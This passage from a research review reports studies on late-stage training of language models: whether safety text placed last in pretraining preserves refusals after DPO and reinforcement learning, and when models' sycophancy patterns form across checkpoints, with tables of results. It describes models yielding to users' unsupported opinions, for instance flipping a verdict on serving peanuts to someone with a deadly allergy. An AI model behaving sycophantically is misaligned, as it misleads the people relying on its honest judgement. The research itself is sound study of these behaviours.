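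Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned all six copies identically on 100,000 example conversations, some of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards the copies were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. They next applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Every copy was trained on the same answer pairs, which rewarded helpfulness, so refusals declined as a side effect. The table shows the fall in refusals in percentage points, averaged over three seeds, after removing test questions that overlapped with the safety text.

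| Test of harmful requests | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe questions | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The copy that ended on safety text had started no higher, so it kept more of what fine-tuning had taught both copies. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task gave the same contrast. The copy that ended on safety text lost 6.1 points of refusal, while the other lost 16.9. Both reached about 59% accuracy on the arithmetic, so the difference can't come from one copy having learned less from the update.

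The content of the text also mattered. Neither mathematics nor the second kind of web text protected refusals, and the educational text did so only on some tests. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but had no consistent effect, so simple copying of refusal phrases probably does not explain the safety text's effect.

To test whether the order mattered, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. Refusals fell by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and by 36 when it came first, about as much as with no safety text. The 500 million tokens of web text that followed were apparently enough to erase the protection. This is good evidence that a late change can matter because so little training follows it.

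It doesn't show that a more fully trained model is easier to change. When Lu and colleagues gave the same 500 million tokens to later checkpoints, the effect shrank:

| Tokens before the final text | Final text as a share of earlier training | Refusals saved by safety text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4,001 billion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 |

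These figures include the overlapping questions, so the first differs slightly from the one in the previous table. The middle result varied by 4.5 points between seeds and could well be zero.

Lu and colleagues interpret the table as an effect of the share of safety text. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, they also found a clear effect from 50 million tokens of safety text and almost none from 5 million. But less safety text should have less effect regardless of the training before it, and the later checkpoints differ in more than the share. For the finished model, a 1% share would be about 40 billion tokens, close to the 50 billion that Watts and colleagues used for their late stage of training. Lu and colleagues did not test that much safety text on the finished model, so its effect after a normal length of pretraining is still unknown.

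The protection didn't clearly make the model safer either. The copy that ended on safety text also refused more harmless requests, lost about 0.9 points of general ability, and produced output that was at most slightly less harmful according to a separate classifier. Repeating the experiment with Pythia-1B gave a similar contrast, though the two copies were less well matched after fine-tuning.

### When a model's pattern of sycophancy forms

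Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give in to a user who offers an opinion but no new evidence. Huang and Cai (2026) measured it in 741 checkpoints of 30 open models, from early pretraining to release, in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*. They showed each checkpoint a short account of a person's action and a verdict on it, "wrong" or "acceptable", written as if the model had already given it. A user message then stated the opposite opinion. The score is the probability that the model switches its verdict after this message, minus the probability that it switches after a neutral one.

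How much a model gives in on average is a separate measure from which questions it gives in on. The average was usually well above zero before post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In OLMo-3 7B, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when instruction-style data entered late in pretraining. In Apertus 8B, most of the increase came with fine-tuning on example answers. From the end of pretraining to release, the average typically changed by about 0.11, rising in some models and falling in others.

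The pattern across questions formed much later. Huang and Cai tried to predict each released model's pattern from its earlier checkpoints, after allowing for how those checkpoints answered without pressure. A score of 0 means the checkpoint adds nothing to the prediction, and 1 means it predicts the pattern perfectly. Checkpoints from the end of pretraining typically scored 0.03, while those from after preference training scored between 0.78 and 0.97 in most of the models followed through that stage.

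Models that share the same pretraining can therefore have different weak points. Hermes-3 and Meta's own assistant both come from Llama-3.1 8B. In one account, a person put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The user's opposing opinion raised the chance of a switch from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant.

A checkpoint from near the end of training may resemble the released model partly because few updates separate them, but that is probably not the whole explanation, since neighbouring checkpoints in pretraining usually shared little of their pattern. The training route also matters. In five models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, without example answers, the pretrained model predicted the final pattern much better, with scores from 0.33 to 0.94.

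The pattern's late formation shows that later training can change the details of a behaviour while leaving its average strength much the same. It doesn't show that the model had become more sensitive to a given update, because post-training also differs from pretraining in its data, objective and length, and Huang and Cai don't claim to have isolated a cause.

The results bear on the three meanings as follows.

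| Evidence | Meaning it bears on | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, rounding and fine-tuning after longer pretraining (Springer and colleagues, Watts and colleagues) | Damage to performance | More damage, at least in small models with very many tokens per weight |
| Jumps when the learning rate falls (Rofin and colleagues, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues) | Damage to performance | More damage, with learning-rate decay as a major cause |
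| Pretraining at a constant learning rate (Yano and colleagues) | Damage and learning together | Better results after fine-tuning, without separating the two |
| Loss of plasticity in small networks and reinforcement learning | Learning new material | Less ready learning, with mixed results for language models |
| Safety text first or last (Lu and colleagues) | Time for correction | More influence for the text that comes last |
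| Patterns of sycophancy (Huang and Cai) | Time for correction | Consistent with more influence for late training, but its content differs too |
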